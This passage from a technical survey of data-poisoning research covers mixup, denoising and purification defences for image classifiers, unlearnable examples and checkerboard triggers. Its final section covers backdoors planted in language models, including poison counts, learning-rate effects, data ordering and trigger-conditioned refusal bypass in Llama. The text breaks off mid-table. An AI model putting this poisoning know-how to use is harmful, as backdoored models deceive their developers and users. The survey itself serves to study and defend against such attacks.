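$$1-0.99^4\approx 3.9\%$$

and in nearly all of these the other three images are clean. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that this dilutes the poisons until they stop working.

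Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because each poison also turns up more often. If the victim makes as many blends per epoch as there are images, each image appears in $k$ of them. Let $D(x,y)$ describe how the training gradient responds to small pixel changes in an image $x$ with label $y$. To a first approximation, a poison's change $\Delta_i$ then adds this much to the gradients over an epoch:

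$$\sum_{b=1}^{k}D(\hat x_b,\hat y_b)\,\frac{\Delta_i}{k}$$

The pattern is $k$ times weaker, but there are $k$ terms, so the two effects cancel. However, $D$ changes. The attacker chose a pattern that works on one particular photograph of a dog, and the victim now trains on it in a blend of that photograph with, say, a ship, a cat and a truck.

Blending images with mixup also affects the victim network, training it to change its output steadily along the straight line between two images. Borgnia and colleagues expected this to flatten the erratic bend in the class boundary that a targeted attack depends on.

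The random weights may explain why mixing four images protects better than mixing two. In the 2020 version of their work, Borgnia and colleagues drew the weights so that every split was equally likely. Each poison then makes up at least 90% of a blend about eight times in 40 epochs of two-way mixup, while only about one poison in seven would do so even once in 40 epochs of four-way mixup.

CutMix and cutout remove part of the pattern but leave the remaining pixels at full strength, so we might expect them to work better against a small patch that a rectangle can remove entirely than against a change spread over the whole image.

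### Gradient matching against mixing victims

Borgnia and colleagues tested these augmentations against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, with a poison budget of 1% and an ε of 16. Each run drew a new target and label and trained a new ResNet-18 with crops and flips as well as the augmentation being tested. The unaware attacker accounted only for the crops and flips, while the adaptive attacker trained the surrogate with the same augmentation as the victim. The success rates for the five augmentations come from *DP-InstaHide*, and the baseline and accuracy figures come from the 2020 version.

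| Added augmentation | Success, unaware attacker | Success, adaptive attacker | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Two-way mixup | 45% | 73% | 91.5% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

Borgnia and colleagues say that each figure averages 20 trials, but some seem to come from fewer. The unrounded figure for adaptive cutout is 81.25%, which fits 13 successes in 16 runs, and the figure for adaptive mixup is 72.73%, which fits 8 in 11.

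Ordinary mixup halved the unaware attacker's success, a drop too large to be chance, and barely reduced accuracy. Against the adaptive attacker, success fell from 90% to 73%, which could easily be chance. The benefit of planning was clearest with four-way mixup, where success rose from 5% to 55% when the attacker knew about the defence. Only MaxUp with cutout kept the adaptive attacker's success low, and it reduced accuracy by six percentage points. Gradient noise did worse on both measures, with 40% adaptive success and 81.6% accuracy.

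CutMix seems to reverse the trend, because the attacker who knew about it did worse than the one who didn't. But with 20 trials per cell, the 15-point gap is only about one standard error, so it may be due to chance. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that an attacker can't know where the rectangle will fall, whereas mixup always leaves the whole pattern in the blend. This could explain why planning for CutMix didn't help, but not why it would hurt.

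The choice of targets alone can produce gaps this large. When Xu and colleagues tried to make VGG-13 networks label images "bird", gradient matching succeeded 22% of the time on the targets that clean networks classified most consistently and 100% of the time on the least consistent. Having a few more hard-to-poison targets in one set of 20 would lower its average success rate by 15 points.

The protection was weaker in tests by He and colleagues, where mixup lowered the success rate of ordinary gradient matching by about 15 points and cutout did not lower it.

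The adaptive attacker in the 2020 experiments may also have been weaker than it could have been. Borgnia and colleagues describe adding the augmentation to the surrogate's training, but they don't describe blending the poisons with other images while adjusting their pixels. With crops and flips, applying the augmentation during crafting restored nearly all of the attack's success. An attacker could do the same with mixup by averaging the gradient alignment over random partner images, though these vary far more than shifts of a few pixels.

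### Other attacks and a larger dataset

On ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded in nine of ten trials without mixing, five with two-way mixup and three with four-way mixup. Four-way mixup clearly helped, but ten trials are too few to show that it worked better than two-way mixup. The attackers did not know that the victim would use mixup. Borgnia and colleagues give the poisoning budget as 0.01%, "as in the original work", although Geiping and colleagues reported their main ImageNet results at 0.05% and 0.1%.

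They also tested four older attacks in the framework of the Schwarzschild benchmark, with 20 trials each.

| Attack | No mixing | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Convex polytope | 95% | 70% | 50% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 65% | 25% | 15% |

Feature collision almost stopped working, while convex polytope still succeeded more than half as often as before. Borgnia and colleagues say this is because feature collision crafts each poison independently, whereas convex polytope surrounds the target with several. Their explanation is consistent with the theorem behind convex polytope, which applies under any augmentation as long as the target stays inside the polytope and the victim model still fits the poisons.

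The 65% baseline for the clean-label backdoor suggests that the victims trained without the full set of ordinary measures, which had already stopped this attack in the earlier benchmark. Any augmentation that disturbs the corner patch might therefore provide some of the protection shown in the table.

Borgnia and colleagues tested a simpler backdoor by putting a visible four-by-four-pixel patch on training images of one class, without changing their labels, and then adding the patch to test images of another class. When every training image in the first class carried the patch, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time without mixing, 99.8% with mixup and 14.1% with CutMix. Mixup fades the patch, but CutMix often cuts it out, so the network sees part of the class without the patch and has to learn other features. CutMix also raised clean accuracy from 85.0% to 94.2%. When only 10% of the class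 carried the patch, the attack succeeded 45.6% of the time without mixing, 23.9% with mixup and 7.0% with CutMix.

*The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) warns that CutMix can also copy a trigger into clean images, because a pasted rectangle may contain the whole pattern. In these experiments, the benefit of separating the patch from its class evidently outweighed this risk.

### What the privacy guarantee promises

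*DP-InstaHide* also offers a mathematical argument for mixing. The paper adapts InstaHide, a method meant to keep training images private by blending them and multiplying the result by random masks. Other researchers soon broke InstaHide's privacy protection. Borgnia and colleagues replaced the masks with random noise, which allowed them to prove a differential-privacy guarantee.

The victim averages $k$ randomly chosen images from a set of $n$ and adds noise from a Laplace distribution of scale $\sigma$ to every pixel. The proof assumes that any two images differ by at most one when we add up the differences over all pixels. If the attacker changes one image, the average moves by at most $1/k$, and the noise ensures that no blend becomes more than $e^{1/(k\sigma)}$ times as likely or unlikely. For a training set of $T$ blends, the privacy parameter $\alpha$ therefore satisfies

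$$\alpha\le\frac{T}{k\sigma}$$

Blending four images cuts this bound to a quarter of its value. Borgnia and colleagues describe the improvement as at least $k$-fold.

That description fits the simple bound better than the sharper formula in the same theorem. Only a share $k/n$ of the blends contains any given image, which gives

$$\alpha=T\log\Big(1+\frac kn\big(e^{1/(k\sigma)}-1\big)\Big)$$

When the noise is strong, this is close to $T/(n\sigma)$, which doesn't depend on $k$ because each blend hides an image $k$ times as well, but $k$ times as many blends contain it. When the noise is weak, the sharper formula can improve by much more than a factor of $k$, but $\alpha$ is then too large to be useful.

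With 50,000 four-way blends of CIFAR-10 images and a noise scale of 16 out of 255, $\alpha$ would be about 210 even if the images met the proof's assumption, far above the 1 that counts as strong privacy. They don't meet that assumption, because each image has 3,072 colour values and two images can differ by far more than one in total. Making fresh blends in each of 40 epochs would multiply $\alpha$ by 40. At these settings, the guarantee wouldn't rule out complete success even for a single poison.

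The noise still helped in experiments. Adding Laplace noise of scale 16 to MaxUp completely stopped the adaptive version of gradient matching from working. Borgnia and colleagues also found that the theory predicted "surprisingly well" how poisoning success varied with the noise and the number of images mixed. The formula may be useful for comparing settings, even where it guarantees nothing.

### Denoising the training set

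A victim can also try to remove the poisons' patterns before training. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) add Gaussian noise to every training image, then use a ready-made diffusion model to estimate the clean image in a single step. The noise obscures small patterns, and the diffusion model is unlikely to restore them because it has learned what natural images look like. The victim then trains on the denoised images as usual.

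The tests used CIFAR-10, with 100 runs per attack. The table covers networks trained from scratch when the attacker knew the architecture. "Length bound" means the attacker limited the overall size of each image's change instead of the change to each pixel, so a few pixels could change by much more than 16. The accuracy column comes from the Witches' Brew runs with ε = 16.

| Noise level | Witches' Brew, ε = 16 | Witches' Brew, length bound | Sleeper Agent, ε = 16 | Sleeper Agent, length bound | Clean accuracy |
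|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 65% | 71% | 35% | 40.5% | 92.3% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 54% | 17% | 66.5% | 86.5% |
| 0.25 | 3% | 10% | 8% | 19.5% | 71.9% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 11% | 9.5% | 13% | 46.0% |

Light denoising stopped most gradient-matching attacks that used the ordinary pixel bound and lowered accuracy by about six points. It was much less effective against poisons with a length bound, and Sleeper Agent became more successful. Stopping those poisons required a noise level of 0.25, which lowered accuracy by 20 points. At 0.5, the networks misclassified more than half of all images. If they spread those errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, a target would receive the attacker's label about 6% of the time without any poisoning, so most of the remaining success may not be due to the attack.

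Victims that fine-tuned a pre-trained network lost much less accuracy. With ε at 16, the lightest denoising cut the success rate of bullseye polytope from 100% to 0% and that of feature collision from 68.8% to 0%, while accuracy fell by about 0.3 points. The result didn't fully hold on TinyImageNet, where bullseye polytope still succeeded 100% of the time at a noise level of 0.1. That figure may come from only a few runs, because neighbouring results of 33.3% and 16.7% can't come from 100 trials.

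Hong, Carlini and Kurakin tried two ways to recover the accuracy lost when training from scratch on denoised images. Training for ten epochs on the original, possibly poisoned images before switching to denoised ones helped very little, raising accuracy from 71.9% to 72.7% at a noise level of 0.25. Starting from a network pre-trained on ImageNet raised it to 79.0% at the same noise level, and gradient matching never succeeded. But even without denoising, it succeeded against the pre-trained network only 14% of the time, so pre-training accounts for much of the protection.

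The paper on denoising describes it as the most effective of the defences compared, but its results for training from scratch were close to those of another defence, FrieNDs. FrieNDs, which adds noise chosen to do little harm to accuracy, held gradient matching to a success rate of 8% with an accuracy of 87.6%. Denoising held it to 9% with an accuracy of 86.5%.

### The certificate and the attacks it covers

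To certify a prediction, the victim repeats the whole procedure many times with fresh noise, trains a network each time, and lets the networks vote on the test image. If the winning label has probability $p$ over these repetitions, then no change to the training set smaller than

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The victim estimates a lower limit for $p$ from the votes. The idea is that if large random changes to the training images hardly ever alter the prediction, a much smaller change can't alter it either, even one that an attacker chose carefully.

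This holds for any targeted attack, including an adaptive one, but the limit applies to the combined change across the whole training set. If 10,000 networks all agree, the victim can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of about $3.2\sigma$. Changing every value in a single CIFAR-10 image by 16 produces a change of length 3.48, so even at a noise level of 1 the certificate would not cover one such poison. The changes in 500 such poisons have a combined length of about 78. The certificate also doesn't cover backdoors, because the attacker changes the test image as well.

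The experiments therefore show protection far beyond what the certificate can prove. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin say either the certificate is too cautious or current attacks don't make full use of the changes they are allowed. They suspect the attacks are weak, and write that "clean-label poisoning has been studied in adversary-friendly settings". They think an attacker who may change pixels by up to 16 should be able to make poisons that survive mild denoising.

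That criticism is fair for the published attacks, but the experiments also favour the defender, because the attackers used their original crafting settings and did not account for the denoiser. Four-way mixup similarly looked far stronger than it was when tested against an unaware attacker, who succeeded only 5% of the time. An attacker who included noise and denoising in the crafting might do much better, or might find that no pattern within the pixel bound survives.

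### Newer purifiers

*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the diffusion model with a network that divides a CIFAR-10 image into an eight-by-eight grid, describes each cell with one of 512 learned codes, and redraws the image from those codes. A small perturbation often leaves the nearest code unchanged, in which case the redrawn image doesn't contain the perturbation. The network learned its codes from the poisoned training set, so the victim doesn't need separate clean images.

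With 1% of the data poisoned, this reduced gradient matching's success rate from 44% to 0%, while accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.8%. A slower diffusion-based purifier and JPEG compression also reduced the success rate to 0%, with accuracies of 90.9% and 90.0% respectively. Since JPEG compression can stop the attack, these poisons probably depend on fine detail that almost any smoothing or compression removes. The main advantage of the purifiers over JPEG is that they preserve more accuracy.

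Branch and colleagues write that attackers can't bypass their bottleneck, but they don't test an attack designed to do so. *ECLIPSE* (2024) tests an adaptive attack on its own diffusion-based purifier and reports that the defence remains effective. But the poisons it tests aim to cause general damage, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker with one target and a 1% budget.

Two papers from 2026 suggest caution about any general answer. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* surveys attacks that damage a model's overall performance and concludes that augmentation affects poisons unpredictably. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* studies victims who add generated images to their training sets. Existing clean-label backdoors lost much of their effect when the attacker applied them directly to such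 images, but a new attack designed for this setting worked well and withstood the defences tested.

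## Perturbations that the network learns as easy features

Most of the poisons weakened by mixing and denoising push the victim's weights in a direction the attacker computed beforehand. Other poisons carry a simple pattern that predicts the label, which the victim's network learns during training. Whatever learning rate or batch size the victim chooses, training lowers the training loss, and using the pattern is an easy way to lower it.

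### Why such a pattern should carry over

Suppose a classifier separates dogs ($y=1$) from ships ($y=-1$), and the attacker adds a faint pattern to every dog and its negative to every ship. Let $a>0$ be the strength of the pattern in one of the classifier's features, $w$ the weight on that feature, and $h(x)$ the part of the score that comes from the content of the photograph. The score and the loss are

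$$f=w\,a\,y+h(x),\qquad \ell=\log\big(1+e^{-yf}\big)$$

and the gradient for the pattern's weight is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}=-a\,q,\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+e^{yf}}$$

Here $q$ is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label. It is always positive, so every perturbed image pushes $w$ upwards, in any batch and at any weights. The learning rate changes how fast $w$ grows, and weight decay limits how large it gets, but neither reverses its direction. With gradient matching, by contrast, whether a poison's push helps the attacker depends on the victim's current weights.

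The gradients from the photograph's content are also multiplied by $q$. Once the pattern has made the classifier confident, $q$ is close to zero, so the classifier learns very little from the content. Test images don't carry the pattern, so the classifier does badly on them.

This is only a sketch, because a deep network has to learn the feature as well as its weight. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, 2021) found good evidence for it in attacks meant to cause general damage. The perturbations in these attacks are almost linearly separable, so a linear classifier can recover nearly all the labels from the perturbations alone. Artificial perturbations with this property worked as well as carefully crafted ones, and took seconds to make for ImageNet instead of dozens of hours. Researchers have since built a damaging dataset without linear separability, so the property isn't strictly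 necessary.

### Unlearnable examples

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, a different group from the one behind MetaPoison, wanted to let people share photographs that are useless for training. The "attacker" here is someone protecting their own data, who perturbs the images so that a model trained on them fails on clean ones. Their error-minimising noise solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L\big(F(x+\delta,\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

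On CIFAR-10, the procedure trains a surrogate for ten steps to lower the training loss, adjusts the noise to lower it further, and repeats until the surrogate makes almost no errors on the perturbed images. The noise can be different for each image or the same for a whole class.

With every training image perturbed and ε at 8, a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images fell from about 95% to 19.9% for per-image noise and 16.4% for per-class noise. Random guessing would give 10%. The victims' training already included random shifts, crops, flips and rotations. Per-image noise crafted on ResNet-18 also reduced the accuracy of a DenseNet-121 to 20.3% and a VGG-11 to 29.0%, so the attack remained largely effective when the victim used a different architecture.

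Huang, Ma and colleagues wrote that per-image noise, unlike per-class noise, has no explicit correlation with the label. The separability that Yu found suggests that a correlation can still arise, because the crafting procedure optimizes the noise to make the label easier to predict.

The length of training matters for cruder patterns. Adding one random pattern per class also ruined the final network, but a victim could avoid most of the damage by stopping training at around epoch 15, whereas error-minimising noise stayed effective throughout.

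The noise works only if it covers nearly all the data. When Huang, Ma and colleagues left a random 20% of the images clean, accuracy rose to 86.9% with per-image noise, slightly above the 84.3% from training on the clean images alone. We would expect this from the sketch above, because clean images don't carry the pattern, so their $q$ stays large until the network learns from their content.

A protector can still hide one class by perturbing every training example in it. One face-recognition test added the noise to every training photograph of 50 of the 10,575 people. The network recognised those 50 people in 16% of clean test photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else.

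### Autoregressive perturbations

Error-minimising noise still needs a surrogate, even though the result depends little on which one. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, generate noise from a fixed rule without training anything. Within a window of three by three pixels, the last value is a weighted sum of the eight before it:

$$z_t=\beta_1z_{t-1}+\beta_2z_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_8z_{t-8}$$

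Each class has its own coefficients $\beta$ for each colour channel. To make the noise for one image, the procedure starts with random values along two edges, applies the rule across the image, discards the starting values and scales the result. Images of the same class therefore get different noise that follows the same rule.

A convolutional network can recognise the rule with a single small filter. If the filter computes the weighted sum and subtracts $z_t$, its output is zero wherever the noise follows the rule. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues hand-built a three-layer network that classifies the noise perfectly this way. The coefficients add up to one, so the filter also outputs zero on any area of uniform colour, and smooth parts of a photograph interfere little with detection.

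They limited the L2 norm of each image's change to 1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, this changes each pixel value by about 4.6 on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The table shows ResNet-18 accuracy on clean test images, so lower numbers mean a stronger poison. All victims also used ordinary crops and flips.

| Perturbation | No further augmentation | Cutout | CutMix | Mixup |
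|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, per image (Huang, Ma and colleagues) | 19.9% | 19.3% | 22.4% | 58.5% |
| Error-minimising, per class (Huang, Ma and colleagues) | 16.4% | 14.6% | 16.2% | 17.6% |
| Error-minimising, per image (Sandoval-Segura and colleagues) | 26.9% | 29.4% | 25.0% | 43.4% |
| Autoregressive | 11.8% | 11.9% | 11.2% | 11.4% |

Cutout and CutMix barely helped, probably because the network can still learn the pattern from the part they leave. Mixup recovered some accuracy against per-image error-minimising noise but none against autoregressive noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues explain that fading the noise doesn't change the relation between neighbouring pixels, so the filter still gives zero. That can't fully explain the mixup result, because a blended image also contains the second image's noise, which usually follows another class's rule.

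Autoregressive noise also worked on every architecture tested. Accuracy was between 9% and 15% on six convolutional networks and 19.7% on a vision transformer, compared with 41% for error-minimising noise on the same transformer. The same ten sets of rules also worked on two other ten-class datasets. The noise is made without a surrogate model, so the person making it doesn't have to guess the victim's learning rate, batch size or augmentation.

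Clean data still weakens the effect. When 40% of the images were clean, the network reached 87.6% accuracy, compared with 90.8% when it trained on those clean images alone. When only 5% were clean, it reached 62.7%, compared with 75.0% on the clean images alone. In both cases, adding the poisoned images lowered accuracy.

### Greyscale, compression and stronger augmentation

Ordinary augmentation wasn't designed to remove these patterns, and some simple image processing removes them much more effectively. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tested twelve attacks of this kind and found all of them vulnerable to greyscale conversion or JPEG compression. On average, these two methods restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 82%.

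Greyscale and JPEG remove different patterns. A briefly trained surrogate tends to produce coarse colour patterns, such as error-minimising noise. JPEG largely preserves these, but they fade when greyscale merges the colour channels. A fully trained surrogate tends to produce fine detail, which JPEG discards. JPEG also defeats autoregressive noise, because the filter works only while neighbouring pixels keep their exact relation. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* also tested poisons designed with the compression in mind, but they didn't reliably survive it.

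Stronger augmentation can also work if the victim chooses it to disrupt the pattern. In *Learning the Unlearnable*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) make several heavily altered versions of each image and train on the one with the highest loss, much as MaxUp does. A version in which the pattern still works has a low loss, so the victim tends to skip it. This method restored accuracy to nearly what training on clean data gives.

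On perturbed data, an automatic search for augmentations may favour those that leave the pattern intact. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) points out that such searches usually look for augmentations that lower the training loss. The paper therefore uses an adversarial objective for its search.

Adversarial training also recovers much of the lost accuracy. In the experiments by Huang, Ma and colleagues, it raised accuracy to about 85%. The small changes that it makes to each image can cancel the noise, which was designed to lower the ordinary training loss. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) responds by choosing noise that keeps the loss low even after the victim's worst small change:

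$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{\delta}\ \max_{\rho}\ \mathcal L\big(F(x+\delta+\rho,\theta),\,y\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the change made in adversarial training. This works only up to a point. According to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), that method and a similar successor fail once the victim's changes may be more than about half as large as the poisoner's. *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also found the protection limited and proposed noise crafted against a simulation of the poisoned model's training, which brings back some dependence on a guessed training run. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* offers another variant, with the best results so far under adversarial training. It confirms that crops and flips make little difference to any of the existing methods.

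*Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) found that no older countermeasure works equally well against all these variants. Its own diffusion-based purifier gave the best accuracy in all but one comparison, where compression did 0.6 points better. The patterns are also easy to detect because they are simple. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* reports that simple networks can detect every existing kind.

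### Checkerboard

A victim can usually tell that unlearnable data has ruined a model because the model's accuracy is so low. A backdoor attack can make the network learn an easy feature without such a drop in accuracy. The attacker adds the same pattern to a few images of one class and later uses it as the trigger. The other training images stay clean, so the network still learns its ordinary task.

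Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, looked for the pattern that would stand out most from ordinary photographs. Let $\delta$ be the pattern, $\alpha$ its strength and $\Sigma$ the covariance of natural images, which describes how their pixels vary together. For any linear measurement $v$ of an image, adding the trigger shifts the average by $\alpha v^\top\delta$, while the natural variance is $v^\top\Sigma v$. The Fisher discriminant ratio compares the squared shift with the variance of the clean and triggered images together. At the best choice of $v$, it equals

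$$\max_{v}\ \frac{(\alpha\,v^\top\delta)^2}{2\,v^\top\Sigma v}=\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

This quantity is large when the pattern points in a direction in which natural images hardly vary. The formula contains no network weights or training settings.

The attacker doesn't know $\Sigma$, so Yang and colleagues replace its inverse with a general assumption that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar. They also use the same pattern $g$ in all three colour channels. The problem becomes

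$$\max_{-1\le g_i\le 1}\ b\sum_{(i,j)}(g_i-g_j)^2+c\sum_i g_i^2,\qquad b,c>0$$

where the first sum covers every pair of pixels that share a side. Each squared difference is at most 4 and each $g_i^2$ is at most 1. A checkerboard that alternates between +1 and −1 reaches all these limits at once, because every pixel has the opposite sign from its neighbours. It and its negative are the only solutions, whatever the values of $b$ and $c$.

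The objective predicts only part of what a network learns. Yang and colleagues compared patterns on CIFAR-10 with the same small poison budget. As expected, the checkerboard succeeded on 95.7% of triggered images and random noise on 0.6%. But horizontal and vertical stripes reached 58.4% and 84.0%, although they tie on the objective under the eight-neighbour assumption that motivates them. When they estimated $\Sigma$ from real images and let the colour channels differ, the resulting pattern reached only 10.2%, although it had more freedom to raise the original objective. Requiring the channels to match, which restricts the pattern to changes in brightness, raised this to 93.5%. This restriction therefore matters a great deal, and it comes from a judgement about what networks learn easily, not from the objective.

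### Results across architectures and settings

On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues poisoned 20 of the 50,000 images with $\alpha$ at 10. Clean accuracy stayed at about 94.5%, and clean networks gave the attacker's label to only 5.2% of triggered images. Poisoning a single image gave a success rate of 74.4%.

Most rival attacks, including Sleeper Agent, scored close to zero with 20 poisons, far fewer than they were designed to use. With 500 poisons and their published settings, most succeeded on more than 60% of images, and several on more than 90%. The comparison therefore shows only that Checkerboard needs fewer poisons.

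| Victim | Training | Poisons | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, from scratch | 20 | 95.7% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10, from scratch | 20 | 92.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | CIFAR-10, from scratch | 20 | 89.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10, from scratch | 20 | 98.8% |
| ViT-Small | CIFAR-10, from scratch | 20 | 35.8% |
| ViT-Small | CIFAR-10, from scratch | 100 | 53.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 100 ImageNet classes, from scratch | 520 | 83.8% |
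| ResNet-50 | 100 ImageNet classes, fine-tuned | 520 | 82.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 100 ImageNet classes, fine-tuned | 520 | 84.5% |
| Swin-T | 100 ImageNet classes, fine-tuned | 520 | 79.2% |

The ImageNet rows are the best evidence about training settings. The victim trained from scratch used SGD, a learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 256 and a weight decay of 0.0001. The fine-tuned victims used AdamW, a learning rate of 0.0001, a batch size of 64 and a weight decay of 0.05. Success rates still ranged only from 79.2% to 84.5%. But the architecture and starting weights changed too, and Yang and colleagues didn't vary one setting at a time, so opposite effects could have cancelled out.

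They used standard spatial augmentation throughout and did not test mixup, CutMix or training without augmentation. A convolutional network can still use a one-pixel checkerboard after random crops and flips. Shifting the checkerboard by one pixel turns it into its negative, and so does mirroring an image with an even width. The pattern therefore cancels completely when averaged over flips, and a classifier with a fixed weight for each pixel couldn't use it. But a convolutional filter that responds to alternating pixels gives the same output for the negative pattern, only shifted by one position, so the two are the same after a ReLU and an average over positions.

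### Filtering the checkerboard

The pattern's fast alternation makes it stand out but also makes it easy to filter. Moderate Gaussian blur cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 0.7% and left accuracy at 93.1%. JPEG compression at quality 85 had a similar effect. Removing a small block of the highest frequencies reduced success to 1.2% without lowering accuracy. Greyscale conversion should be much less useful, because the pattern is the same in every colour channel.

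An attacker who expects blurring can use squares two pixels wide. When Yang and colleagues did this and raised the number of poisons from 20 to 100, the attack succeeded on 70.8% of images under the same blur and 47.5% under the same JPEG compression. The coarser pattern is harder to learn, and with 20 poisons it succeeded on only 33.9% of images even without a filter. Doubling the trigger's strength at test time raised success under blur to 99.8% but made the trigger easier to see.

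Yang and colleagues conclude that filtering doesn't fundamentally weaken the attack. That seems too strong, since the attacker had to use five times as many poisons and accept a lower success rate at the original trigger strength. The attacker also had to know about the filter in advance, which means guessing how the victim will train.

### Averaging over runs or not depending on them

MetaPoison averages over many simulated training runs, so it is most reliable when the victim resembles the surrogates, and covering each additional setting takes more computation. Poisons that rely on an easy feature don't need this averaging, because using the feature helps any network fit the training data. Making the checkerboard poisons took less than a tenth of a second.

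Attacks that rely on an easy feature have a narrower choice of goals. A targeted attack has to change the label the network gives to one unaltered photograph, and a planted pattern can't do that directly because the photograph doesn't contain it. Unlike MetaPoison, an attack that relies on an easy feature must either add the pattern to the test image as a trigger or put it in so much of the training data that the network never learns the real content.

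Even an attack that uses a trigger can require poisoning a large share of a class. The 520 ImageNet poisons were only 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the attacker's chosen class. Unlearnable examples require perturbing almost all of a class or dataset, so they suit someone protecting their own photographs better than an outsider who can add only a few images to a scraped dataset.

JPEG compression also stopped gradient matching in the experiments by Branch and colleagues, so steering a run doesn't protect a poison from compression. A checkerboard is easier to adapt to a filter, though, because the attacker can widen the squares without training anything. An attacker who matches gradients has to craft the poisons again with the filter included, and may not find a pattern within ε that still works.

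## Fine-tuning settings and poisoned text in language models

Text has no equivalent of the pixel bound ε that keeps image poisons inconspicuous, because a reader can see every changed word. The label is also text, since it is the response the model learns to give to a prompt. The closest equivalent of a clean-label poison is therefore an example whose response a careful reader would accept as correct and harmless. Much of the research on poisoned language models uses examples that don't meet this standard, but some of it directly measures how training settings change the number of poisons an attacker needs.

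### How many poisons a language model needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether poisoning a model takes more documents when the training set is larger. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

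Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5-turbo on English questions and answers. To make each poison, they added a trigger to the question and translated the answer into German. The model switched to German on more than 80% of triggered questions once the data contained 50 to 90 poisons, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Those poisons made up 5% to 9% of the smallest set but less than 0.1% of the largest. Each result comes from one to three runs.

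These poisons aren't clean-label, because anyone who read a German answer to an English question, or a document that turned into gibberish, would notice something was wrong.

For the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the success rate with $n_p$ poisons in a training set of $n$ examples:

$$\text{success rate}\approx\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\,n_p}}$$

According to this formula, a training set 100 times as large requires only about five more poisons. The formula puts the 80% mark at 32 to 37 poisons, below the measured range, perhaps because 0.9 is a rounded figure. The formula is more useful for showing how little dataset size matters than for predicting an exact number of poisons.

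The learning rate mattered more. OpenAI's service lets customers scale it with a multiplier. In training sets of 1,000 examples, raising the multiplier from 1 to 16 cut the number of poisons needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. A higher rate therefore helps the attacker, but less than proportionally, since a proportional effect would have cut the number to about 6.

An attacker who guesses the multiplier wrong can compensate by adding more poisons, since about 90 would have been enough at every multiplier tested. MetaPoison used 500 image poisons, which may be why large changes in learning rate reduced its success without eliminating it.

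### Batches, schedules and order

Souly and colleagues tested the make-up of batches only in pretraining. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied how often batches contained poisons and how many each poisoned batch held. Success depended mostly on the total number of poisons the model had seen, but when poisons made up a larger share of each poisoned batch, models needed more of them. With 1,024 examples per batch, 1,024 poisons are spread over about ten batches at a 10% share but only two at a 50% share. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data. This rarely limits real attackers, because their poisons are too sparse to make up a large share of a batch.

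They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and tested different orderings of the data. The poisons contained harmful answers, so they weren't clean-label either. The attack worked best when the poisons came at random points in training. When the poisons all came first, later training on clean data mostly removed the backdoor. When they all came last, 100 or more worked well if the learning rate was constant. They didn't work well if it fell steadily towards zero, because the model was barely changing by the time it reached them.

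The falling learning rate made little difference when the poisons were placed at random. Random placement is the realistic case for an outsider, who can't choose the order of the data.

### When the poison is in the starting weights

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) seems to contradict the finding that a higher learning rate helps the attacker. In that paper, the attacker publishes a pre-trained model that already contains a backdoor, and the victim fine-tunes it on clean data. This isn't clean-label poisoning, since the attacker doesn't touch the victim's data.

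The experiments used BERT, an early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The attack's success rate is the share of negative reviews that the model classified as positive once they contained a trigger word. The table shows results for an attacker who knew the victim's dataset and used the paper's strongest method.

| Change to the victim's fine-tuning | Success | Accuracy on clean reviews |
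|---|---|---|
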